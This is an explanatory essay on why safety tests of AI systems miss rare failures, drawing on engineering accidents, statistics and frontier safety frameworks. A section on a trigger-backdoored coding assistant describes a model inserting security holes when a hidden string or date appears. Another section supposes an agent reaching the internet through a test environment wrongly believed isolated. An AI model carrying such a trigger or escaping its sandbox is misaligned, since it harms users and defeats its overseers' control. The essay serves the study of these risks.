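# Testing Assumed Safety Properties of AI Systems Under Rare and Extreme Conditions

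## Safety properties, tests and rare conditions

Safety testing of AI systems checks whether, and how often, a system fails in ways that could harm people. Developers test systems before release, and outside researchers and government institutes test some of them again afterwards. Other people then act on the results. For example, a hospital buys an imaging tool, a regulator lets driverless taxis carry passengers, or a company gives a program access to its email. They rely on the system to be robust, honest and contained. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) defines robust systems as those that continue to behave as intended under a broad range of circumstances, including unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to make them fail. A contained system stays within the access that its operator gave it. Honesty takes longer to define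 and is explained through an example below.

Tests cover a small part of the circumstances in which a system is used. Most rare and extreme conditions fall outside the tests, and a failure under those conditions can go unnoticed for years, or until the number of users grows.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately attack a system to find inputs that make it fail. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or controlling a browser, rather than only producing text as a plain chatbot does. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model, the tests it ran on the model and the results.

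### One query, many possible answers

A language model continues a text one word or piece of a word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. When a setting called temperature is zero, the software always picks the most likely piece. Higher temperatures give unlikely pieces a greater chance. When the choice is random, the model can refuse the same harmful request many times and then answer it on the next try.

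Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small models, 20 times each, at temperatures from 0 to 1. Another model served as the judge and labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests did not get the same label all 20 times. Labels varied most for requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all for requests about self-harm, which suggests that much of the variation occurs where the line between harmful and harmless is itself unclear. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, changing the judge raised the share of requests with inconsistent labels from 27% to 32%.

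An average rate of unsafe answers can hide prompts that produce them only rarely. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) collected five answers to each of 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark and then, in a separate run, 150 answers to each. The model Qwen 2.5 7B gave unsafe answers 7.50% of the time in the short run and 7.54% in the long one. But of the 4,923 prompts that produced no unsafe answers in the short run, 790 (16%) produced at least one in the long run. For Gemma 3n, the average was 0.63% in both runs, and the corresponding share of prompts was 3.8%. Short runs miss these prompts because a prompt with a 1% chance of an unsafe answer on each try has a 95% chance of producing none in five tries, but only a 22% chance of producing none in 150.

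Some of those 790 may be the judge's mistakes. It agreed with a human scorer on only 80% of 200 sampled answers, and one wrong label in 150 is enough to move a prompt into the failing group. Both experiments used small models, so their percentages are weak evidence about the largest commercial models, but the same mechanism applies to any system that samples its output.

### The five parts of a safety claim

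A safety property is a claim that a system avoids a stated kind of failure over a stated range of conditions. The claim can be checked only if it specifies the system, the range of conditions, what counts as a failure, the tolerated rate of failure, and the date and version for which it holds.

The claim "The model is honest" has almost none of these. A bank that uses a language model to answer customers' questions about fees could, for example, test the following version of the claim.

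> The fee assistant consists of the model, the bank's instructions to it and the fee table it can look up. The version in service on 1 October 2026 answers customers' typed questions in English about account fees. At most one in 100,000 of these answers contradicts the answer the assistant gives to a neutral form of the same question.

The bank's instructions are part of the system because the same model may answer differently if told to keep customers from closing their accounts. The range of conditions excludes telephone calls, other languages, mortgages and conversations that last for hours, so a test of this claim gives no direct evidence about them.

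Most of the difficulty lies in defining the failure. Casper and Mindermann describe dishonesty as an assertion contrary to what the system internally "believes", and incompetence as a failure to form an accurate belief. Researchers can only sometimes infer such a belief from a model's inner workings, so the bank's claim instead compares what the assistant tells a customer with what it answers when the question gives it no reason to be dishonest. If the assistant quotes the same wrong fee both times, it has made an error. This matters just as much to the customer, but it is a failure of accuracy, which the bank needs to cover in a separate claim.

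No finite number of tests can establish a rate of "never", but the bank can measure results against a rate of one in 100,000. The date and version are needed because developers replace models and operators rewrite instructions. Customers also change, and a new kind of account brings questions that earlier tests did not include.

The finished claim is a good deal narrower than the sentence it replaced, and less comforting.

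### Assumed, tested and proven properties

Suppose the bank tests the assistant on questions in English and then opens it to customers who write in Spanish. The assistant's honesty in Spanish is now an assumed property, because the bank relies on it in a decision but has not tested it in that language. The assumption may well be correct, and the English results are some reason to believe it.

The tested range is the set of conditions that the tests covered. Within that range, the bank has a tested property, subject to the limits of its sample. A run of tests with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate but can't prove that the rate is zero.

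A formally proven property has a mathematical proof that it holds for every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody has tried. Such proofs exist for some neural networks. For example, researchers can certify that an image classifier resists any attack that changes the pixels by less than a specified amount. According to the US National Academies study *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), these proofs cover only highly restricted attacks and the methods do not scale to large, deep networks, so engineers must still rely on testing. Engineers must also state precisely what to prove before they can prove it, and it is not clear how to specify, in terms of pixels, that an image contains a car.

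Proofs also depend on assumptions, and Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, ask whether those assumptions might fail in a rare situation that nobody foresaw. A similar problem occurs in robotics, where engineers use a simplified model of a machine to calculate a region of safe operation. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains that real sensors and disturbances are messier than the model, so a region calculated to be safe can still contain pockets where the machine fails.

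All this depends on the specification, the description of what the system should do, which can be wrong. Engineers therefore separate verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification is right for the purpose. For example, a chatbot trained to say what users approve of can learn to pander to each user's opinions, as Casper and Mindermann note, and it would still pass verification because it does what it was trained to do.

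Machine learning blurs the distinction because nobody writes down the full specification. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, called the training data the de facto requirements of a learned system and asked how anyone would know that the data were complete. According to the National Academies, nobody can in practice collect data for every combination of inputs, so the specification will always have gaps.

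### Small rates and large numbers

A demand is one occasion on which a system must behave correctly, such as one query to a language model. The failure probability per demand is the chance that one demand, drawn from actual use, ends in failure. Suppose this probability is one in a million and the model receives a million queries a day. The expected number of failures is one a day. If queries fail independently of one another, the chance of at least one failure on a given day is

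$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 1-\frac{1}{e}\approx 0.63,$$

or 63%. Over a week it is 99.9%.

If a failure occurs once in a million queries, a pre-release test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of producing even one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the use of deployed models at billions of queries a day. At one billion queries a day, the same failure would occur a thousand times a day on average.

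Whether a thousand failures a day are tolerable depends on the failure. A thousand wrong fees are a nuisance for a bank, while a single usable recipe for a nerve agent could be a catastrophe. The single rate of one in a million is also a simplification, because each query has its own elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model produces the unwanted behaviour when it answers that query once. A few queries may account for most of the risk.

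### Five things that "rare" can mean

People call a failure rare for at least five reasons, and a test that is good at finding one kind of rare failure can be useless for finding another.

An **unlikely output** is a bad answer to a common query that the model nearly always handles well. Repeating the query exposes such failures, as it did in the runs of 150 answers.

An **infrequent input** is one that a system rarely encounters but may fail on every time, such as a pedestrian in a Halloween costume for a driverless car. Learned systems are particularly weak on these inputs. The National Academies attribute this to training, which lowers the overall error rate by trading more mistakes on rare cases for fewer on common ones. When a hospital with many veterans or rural patients adopts an imaging system trained on data from a university hospital's patients, cases that were rare in training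 become common and the error rate rises, even though the software is unchanged.

A **value outside the tested range** occurs when a single quantity, such as fog density, conversation length or the number of simultaneous users, is higher or lower than it was in any test. No number of tests inside the range can establish whether the safety property holds outside it.

An **unusual combination** consists of conditions that are each ordinary. Koopman, Kane and Black give the example of an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. Engineers expect all four and may have tested each one without testing them together. They could hardly test every combination, because ten conditions with five settings each give almost ten million combinations.

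A **sought-out case** is one that is rare in ordinary use but that adversaries look for. Its frequency among ordinary users doesn't predict how often it will occur once someone has a reason to find it. Casper and Mindermann cite a 2025 project that invited the public to attack 19 production models and gathered over 60,000 successful exploits.

The categories overlap, since an attacker may search for an unusual combination or repeat one request until an unlikely output appears. Distinguishing them is still useful because a representative test, which includes cases in the same proportions as in actual use, has a fair chance of finding a failure only if ordinary use produces it fairly often.

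### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, as Fortune (2025) reported. Traffic lights went dark, and driverless Waymo taxis stopped at crossings, some in the middle.

The cars had a rule to treat dark signals as four-way stops. In some cases a car also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a concentrated spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and left some cars waiting.

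In a later filing, Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that some signals were out from noon, and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first hours. The requests began to rise well above their usual volume at about 5 pm, and the company suspended its service at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area, and the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself. The company added that not all of the stops were related to dark signals.

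The city's account is harsher and in one respect probably mistaken. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which does not fit with 829 cars. Someone seems to have read a count of stops as a count of vehicles. SFCTA's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals does fit, since it is just under 4% of 1,593. SFCTA also reported harms that are missing from the company's account: a 40-minute ambulance delay, and cars in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors the ratio of remote workers to cars, so outsiders cannot work out at what load the queue began to form.

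A single dark traffic signal is an infrequent input, and Waymo had prepared for it. The trouble came from the number of requests that arrived at the same time. Waymo wrote that the arrangement had been effective during smaller outages, so this one was outside its experience, and its public account mentions no test at such a load. Conditions also combined in an unusual way, since the streets were congested and power cuts at Waymo's own facilities had led it to start recalling cars at about 3 pm. No adversary took part. The failure was also not an unlikely output that more repetitions would have caught, because sending one car through one dark crossing a thousand times would not have shown engineers how the queue behaved when many cars sent requests at once.

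Whether the safety property held depends on what counts as the system, the first of the five parts. It held in the great majority of crossings for a single car, but not for the fleet together with its remote staff. By Waymo's own account, this was largely a failure of validation, since the cars did what the rule required. Waymo had adopted the rule out of caution during early deployment, and said afterwards that it was refining the rule to match its current scale. It has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests.

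### A model with a trigger

In a different sort of case, someone has trained a model to misbehave only in response to a trigger. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code unless the prompt contains a particular string of twelve lower-case letters, in which case it would insert a security hole.

The assistant almost certainly fails when the string is present and otherwise behaves like any sound assistant. Asking the same ordinary question 150 times therefore doesn't help, because the probability that matters is that of the string appearing in the input, not that of sampling a bad output from the same input. A larger representative test is hardly better, because there are about 95 million billion strings of that length and ordinary users would practically never type the right one. Measured over actual use, the probability of failure per demand could be effectively zero.

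Whoever planted the trigger, though, can cause the failure at will by entering the string. Other people rarely enter it, and a failure rate measured in ordinary use describes only their situation.

The assistant might instead misbehave only when two everyday words occur together, an unusual combination that a user may enter by accident. If the trigger is the year 2027, the assistant passes every test in 2026 that uses the true date, and on 1 January 2027 its failure rate jumps from zero to nearly 100%. Even a perfect test record before that date would apply only to the conditions at the time, which is one reason safety claims are dated.

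### Why copies fail together

The date trigger would also set off every copy of the assistant on the same morning. Human drivers at a dark crossing hesitate for different reasons and lengths of time, but Waymo's cars all followed the same rule and waited for the same pool of remote workers. Copies of a language model are even more alike because they run on the same weights.

Koopman, Kane and Black distinguish two causes of correlated failures. Copies of a system share the same software defects, and outside events such as a clock change, a blizzard, a holiday when many people wear unusual costumes, or a coordinated attack affect many copies at once. Either cause undermines the usual statistical analysis of field tests, which assumes that failures are random and independent. Sampling makes language model failures slightly more independent, because an unlikely output on one copy does not make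 the same output likelier on another. But it does not make failures independent on an input where the model reliably fails, and whoever finds such an input can use it on every copy and share it with others.

Operators often count on repairing a defect after it first appears, before it does much damage. This works if failures happen one at a time. If one event triggers the defect across the whole fleet, the losses occur before the repair. Koopman, Kane and Black compare this to a zero-day attack, in which intruders exploit a software flaw before its maker has a fix. Repairs are also specific to the defect, so better handling of dark traffic signals did not address the risk of flat batteries. In July 2026, about half a year after the power cut, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries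 Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*).

Correlation between failures also changes what an operator sees. If a system still averages one failure a day among a million queries, but the failures come in batches of 1,000, each set off by one shared cause, then a batch arrives once every 1,000 days on average. If the batches come at random, about 69% of years pass without a failure, and the operator's record for such a year is identical to that of a system that never fails.

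## How a property comes to be assumed without a test

After a year without failures, an operator will probably conclude that the system is safe, even if the conditions in which it would fail never occurred. People also assume a property holds without testing it because an earlier version was safe, the average score was high, the developer trained for the property, or a supplier vouched for a component.

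### Five routes and their premises

Any of these could lead the bank to assume that its fee assistant is honest. For each one, the last column gives the premise that the bank would need but probably wouldn't write down.

| Route | What the bank knows | What it also has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | The previous model passed the honesty test. | Nothing that honesty depends on has changed, in the assistant or in customers' questions. |
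| Average score | The assistant answered 99.9% of test questions honestly. | The failures are not concentrated in the cases that matter most. |
| Aim of training | The developer trained the model to be honest. | The training worked, and its effect extends to conditions it did not include. |
| Absence of incidents | No customer has complained. | The dangerous conditions have occurred, and someone would have noticed a failure. |
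| Supplier's component | The developer tested the model before selling access to it. | Those tests covered the way the bank uses the model. |

An accurate average can hide a failure that affects only a small group. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 test questions come from customers who want to close their accounts, and that the assistant overstates the closing fee to all ten and answers everyone else honestly. It scores 99.9%, but its failure rate for customers who want to leave is 100%. These customers may not complain, because they have little reason to suspect that the fee is wrong. If the problem came from instructions that the bank wrote after the developer's tests, those tests would not have caught it.

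A developer's statement that it trained a model to be honest describes what the developer wanted, and the model may behave differently. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman described the same confusion between goal and result at NASA. Officials argued that because the shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers.

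### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. It veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that had worked well on the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

The software ran in two identical units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement, one active and one on standby. Part of the software aligned the measuring platform before launch. On Ariane 4, this routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could restart a countdown halted in its last seconds without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. Ariane 4 had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it because its launch preparation was different, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have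 the same software. The Board presumed the engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked.

The routine calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit format, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. On Ariane 4's flight path the number stayed within that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number exceeded the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error, on the assumption that its hardware had failed and the other unit could take over. The standby unit shut down first, and the active one followed within a tenth of a second for the same reason. The main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

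The engineers had looked for this kind of error and identified seven variables that could cause it. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these three had either physical limits or a large margin of safety. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used flight path data to check this reasoning. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification.

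The tests had the same omission. The supplier tested the unit under harsher environmental conditions than those expected on Ariane 5, but never with the new rocket's flight path. The project had planned to include the real units in its many simulations of the complete flight, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. The Board accepted the arguments for this decision as technically valid, but saw a definite risk in assuming that separate qualification, or previous use on Ariane 4, had validated the units for the new rocket. After the accident, a simulation with the units' software and the actual flight path reproduced the failure.

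The supplier relied on a specification that omitted Ariane 5's flight path, and the project relied on the supplier's qualification. The Board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its operating limits, which would have exposed the conflict between those limits and the flight path before launch.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up under some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail surface to push the nose down when a sensor reported too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, and a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS.

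A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights the left sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would activate when it should not. As the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains, the company classified this hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". (The NTSB is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents.) The classification depended on four assumptions about pilots:

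- They would readily recognise the problem and could counter it by using the controls in the normal way.
- Doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
- They would follow the procedure they had memorised for such a failure.

Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

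Boeing put pilots in a simulator, but its engineers moved the tail surface directly instead of simulating the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. A false reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and brings up alerts that the airspeed and altitude displays disagree. The pilots in the simulator therefore had one problem to recognise, without the several simultaneous alarms that the crews of the accident flights faced. After deciding in March 2016 to extend MCAS to lower speeds, Boeing had pilots assess the hazard again in a simulator and kept the classification.

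A different crew had faced the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. After several nose-down movements, the captain switched off the tail's electric motor, and the crew completed the flight with manual control. On the next flight, the crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements over six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the cut-off switches, but the aircraft was still out of balance, and the flight data suggest that the motor later had power again. The NTSB concluded that none of the three crews, including the one that landed safely, had responded as Boeing assumed.

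Boeing told the NTSB that its simulator evaluation of the 737 MAX concerned pilots' response to unintended stabilizer movement, whatever the cause, so the analysis left out the failure of a single sensor. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call the 737 MAX accidents an egregious example of a failure to validate requirements, because nobody had addressed the likelihood and dangers of that fault.

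The NTSB worked from preliminary accident reports and did not present the assumptions as the sole cause. Its seven recommendations to the FAA included having manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure and developing methods for checking assumptions about pilots. The FAA and industry had noted the lack of good methods in a joint study in 2002. Developers of AI agents make a comparable assumption when they rely on a person to catch an agent's mistakes. Showing that person one obvious mistake at a time would not test whether they can catch mistakes during a busy shift with many warnings.

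### The space shuttle's O-rings

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the steel segments of the space shuttle's two booster rockets. On 28 January 1986 one of these joints failed and Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven. *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, describes how NASA and Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, had come to accept damage to the seals.

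Thiokol based the shuttle booster's joint on that of the Titan III, one of the most reliable rockets ever built. But in the Titan, tightly fitting insulation kept most of the gas pressure off the O-ring, while the shuttle's O-rings were designed to take the pressure with only putty in front of them. A 1977 test showed that the shuttle's joint opened slightly under pressure, although the design analysis had predicted it would close.

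Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one of them by 0.053 inches. The review before the next flight did not discuss it. When more damage appeared in 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and cited a laboratory test in which a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. On this basis, the reviewers accepted erosion as a normal part of flying. In April 1985, a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, far more than the 0.070-inch maximum predicted by a newer model, and the flights continued.

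NASA officials claimed a safety factor of three for the space shuttle's O-rings, because the erosion on an earlier flight had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in an experiment. Feynman objected that a safety factor is an allowance for unexpected loads on a part that works as designed. If a new bridge carries its expected load and a crack goes a third of the way through a beam, the design has failed, even if the bridge still stands. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

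On the night before the launch, managers discussed whether cold weather made the damage worse. They compared the flights that had suffered damage and saw no pattern between 53°F and 75°F (12°C and 24°C). They left out the flights without damage. When the Commission included all 24 earlier flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been

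$$\frac{\binom{7}{4}}{\binom{24}{4}}=\frac{35}{10{,}626}\approx 0.003,$$

or about 0.3%. There are reasons not to take this figure too literally. The Commission's counts match the damage to joints between segments, and its own table shows that nozzle joints also suffered damage in warm weather. Still, a joint between segments was the kind that failed, and at launch its temperature was 31°F (about −1°C), 22 degrees Fahrenheit colder than on any previous flight. Even a perfect record would have been a record of warmer conditions.

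In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains the term as departures from a norm gradually becoming ingrained in an organisation. Repeated repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. The Commission put more weight on management's failure to respond to warnings, and concluded that NASA and Thiokol accepted rising risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". Vaughan saw a mistake rather than misconduct, which is in some ways more worrying because, if she is right, conscientious people can repeat the error and replacing the managers would not be enough to prevent it. Setting a limit before the first deviation, and letting nobody relax it merely because a flight survived, would address the problem more directly.

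### Test environments with an open connection

Before testing an AI agent on dangerous tasks, a developer tries to isolate the test environment so that the agent's actions cannot affect anyone outside it. In July and August 2026, AI developers including OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some test environments they had believed to be cut off from the internet were connected to it.

The isolation of a test environment is itself a safety property, but people testing an agent usually assume it. Past experience is a particularly weak reason to assume it. If earlier agents never tried to reach the internet, their tests would have passed whether the connection was open or closed. A more capable or more persistent agent can then be the first to test the barrier. Relying on an inherited check or trusting a supplier can create the same false confidence, since someone may change a network after the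 last check, or a contractor may understand "isolated" differently from the developer.

A developer can test part of this property directly by trying to make outside connections from within the environment before each series of tests, but the result covers only the connections the developer thought to try.

### When understanding justifies an inference

Engineers cannot test everything, so they have to rely on some properties they have not tested. Some tests are impossible. For example, no test bench could reproduce Ariane 5's large accelerations in all directions, so any ground test had to use simulated signals for them. Engineers make up for missing tests by understanding how things work. They do not have to drive every possible lorry across a bridge, because they know how strong the steel is and how the load spreads through the beams.

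Feynman accepted inferences of this kind. He praised the usual way of developing aircraft engines, in which engineers first find the limits of the materials, then test individual parts, and only then build the whole engine. He also described rules that the FAA was considering for cracks in turbine blades. The agency counted any crack as a failure, but it was willing to allow for the time a crack takes to grow into a break. It required careful analysis with known models, within a known range of experience, and for thoroughly tested materials. These demanding conditions are a good test of whether understanding extends to a new situation.

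Ariane's software followed exact rules, so the engineers could have calculated the number that caused the failure for the new flight path, but they left that path out of their analysis. Nobody understood O-ring erosion well enough to make a comparable calculation. Thiokol's erosion model was a curve fitted to data on a similar material, and some of the data points lay at twice or half the value on the curve. The strength of the gas jet also depended on holes in the putty that nobody could predict. Boeing's engineers could calculate how the tail surface would move the aircraft, but they did not know what pilots would do when several alarms went off together.

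A language model is more like the O-rings than the Ariane software. Bloomfield and Rushby write that traditional assurance depends largely on understanding how a system works in every circumstance, which is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. Claims about a model's honesty in new conditions therefore rest mostly on patterns in earlier results. These patterns are still evidence. The fee assistant's results in English may be enough to justify letting it answer questions about small fees in Spanish, but they would be a poor basis for letting it advise customers on whether to sell their homes.

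The argument for inference is stronger for other parts of an AI system, which are ordinary software. If the assistant has no connection to the payment system, nothing it writes can transfer money by itself. Engineers can inspect the connections without predicting what the model will say, though the events of 2026 show that someone has to actually inspect them. In either case, the bank should write down why it expects the property to hold in the new condition, what observation would prove it wrong, and which changes would invalidate the claim.

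### What developers write down

Several AI companies publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how the company will identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

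The scores measure what companies put in writing, and a company may do more or less than its framework requires. The assessors describe their standard as aspirational. They work for SaferAI, which helped to write one of the frameworks, G42's. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its policy that they assessed.

Even so, the results show how hard it is for outsiders to find the assumptions in these documents. In a typical framework, the company promises specific safeguards once a model reaches a given level of capability. The company is assuming that these safeguards will keep the risk tolerable, and a reader can check that assumption only if the company states how much risk it will tolerate and how it expects harm to occur. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining tolerable risk, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.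 Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios of how harm might occur, and no company published estimates of how probable or severe such scenarios would be.

The frameworks also rarely explain why they leave risks out. Most companies monitor two to four kinds of risk, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on giving reasons for excluding others. Cohere did say that it excluded risks such as self-replicating AI because it considered the research on their likelihood immature. A lack of good research is weak evidence that a risk is small, but stating the reason at least lets readers dispute it. No company committed to a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed.

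Limits can also be changed after a result comes in, as happened with the O-rings. According to Stelling and colleagues, a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyberattack tests, and the final framework, published in August, no longer included them. That sequence doesn't establish why xAI removed them. Stelling and colleagues point out that unless companies publish what they changed and why, outsiders cannot easily tell a justified revision from a weakened commitment.

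## What a series of tests without failure shows

A developer that sets a limit in advance, such as one failure in a million queries, has to show that its model stays within that limit. The most direct evidence is a long series of tests without a failure. Simple arithmetic gives the strength of that evidence if four premises hold: the test cases are representative of actual use, the tests are independent of one another, the system stays the same, and the judge (the person or program that decides whether an output counts as a failure) makes no mistakes.

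### The rule of three

Suppose that every demand fails with probability $p$. The chance that $n$ independent demands all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure probability that is still reasonably compatible with a clean series:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p)\approx -p$ for small $p$. A system with a failure probability above $3/n$ would fail at least once in more than 95% of such series, so statisticians call $3/n$ an upper bound at 95% confidence. For 99% confidence the bound is $4.6/n$, because $\ln 0.01\approx -4.6$.

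*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a nuclear power station whose operator offered to show its regulator that the software for shutting down the reactor failed on fewer than one demand in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the approximation gives 4,600 demands without failure, and the exact formula gives 4,603. The parties settled on 5,000. One in 1,000 was a modest target for a reactor, but acceptable because the station had other defences, including a simple backup system without software.

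If a language model answers three million test queries without a failure, its failure probability could still be one in a million, which would mean 1,000 failures a day at a billion queries a day. With only 1,000 failure-free test queries, there could be three million failures a day. In both cases, the real number may be far lower, or zero.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes this kind of calculation with three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds any answer that is not a refusal, and the broadest adds gibberish. A developer should choose the definition before testing, because choosing it afterwards could turn a series with failures into one without any.

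### Ten billion hours of testing

Aviation has long had requirements much stricter than one in a million. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most $10^{-9}$ (one in a billion). A system that just meets this requirement would run for an average of about $10^{10}$ hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. Testing would need to continue beyond that, because a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

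Repairing faults as they appear does not make the method practical. Butler and Finelli took data from a program whose failure probability had fallen with each repair and extrapolated to the level they needed. The program would need 23 repairs, and finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

They did allow an exception for systems that face few demands and that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same requirement depends on how often the system has to act:

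| Time between demands in use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 1.14 million years |
| 1 hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 day | 1.32 years |
| 1 month | 16 days |

A flight control computer acts at least ten times a second, so the exception doesn't apply to it. Butler and Finelli also warned that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that someone has to check every answer.

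Language models look like better candidates for this kind of testing. A developer can run thousands of copies at once, and testing one copy counts as testing all of them because they share the same weights. A service that handles a billion queries a day could run three billion test queries in three days if it did nothing else. If none failed, the failure probability per query would be put below one in a billion.

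But people also use the copies in parallel. To be 95% confident that a period of use will bring at most one failure on average, the developer needs to run three times as many tests without a failure as there will be queries in that period. Covering a year of use therefore takes three years of the service's full capacity. Faster hardware doesn't change this ratio if usage grows with it.

The exception therefore covers a model that receives few demands, even if each one matters a great deal. A hospital that has a model check 1,000 unusual prescriptions a year could use 300,000 tests without a failure to bound the expected number of failures at one in 100 years. The exception does not cover a popular chatbot, and it is of little use for an agent that works on each task for several hours, because each test also takes hours.

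### The chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics to calculate the probability that a system will run for the next year without failure, which the bound $3/n$ does not give. The method starts with a prior, a distribution of belief over the possible failure rates before the test, and updates it with the test results.

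Let $\lambda$ be the unknown number of failures per hour, and suppose the system has run for $x$ hours without one. A flat prior gives every value of $\lambda$ the same weight. The chance of no failure in $x$ hours is $e^{-\lambda x}$, so after the test the distribution of belief is $xe^{-\lambda x}$, where the factor $x$ makes the total probability equal to one. The chance of surviving a further $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$ for any given rate. Averaging over all the rates gives

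$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,x e^{-\lambda x}\,d\lambda=\frac{x}{x+t}.$$

If $t=x$, the result is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failure has a 50:50 chance of lasting another year. Almost the same formula applies to queries instead of hours. A model that has answered three million test queries without a failure has about a 0.3% chance (3 in 1,003) of handling a billion queries in a day without one.

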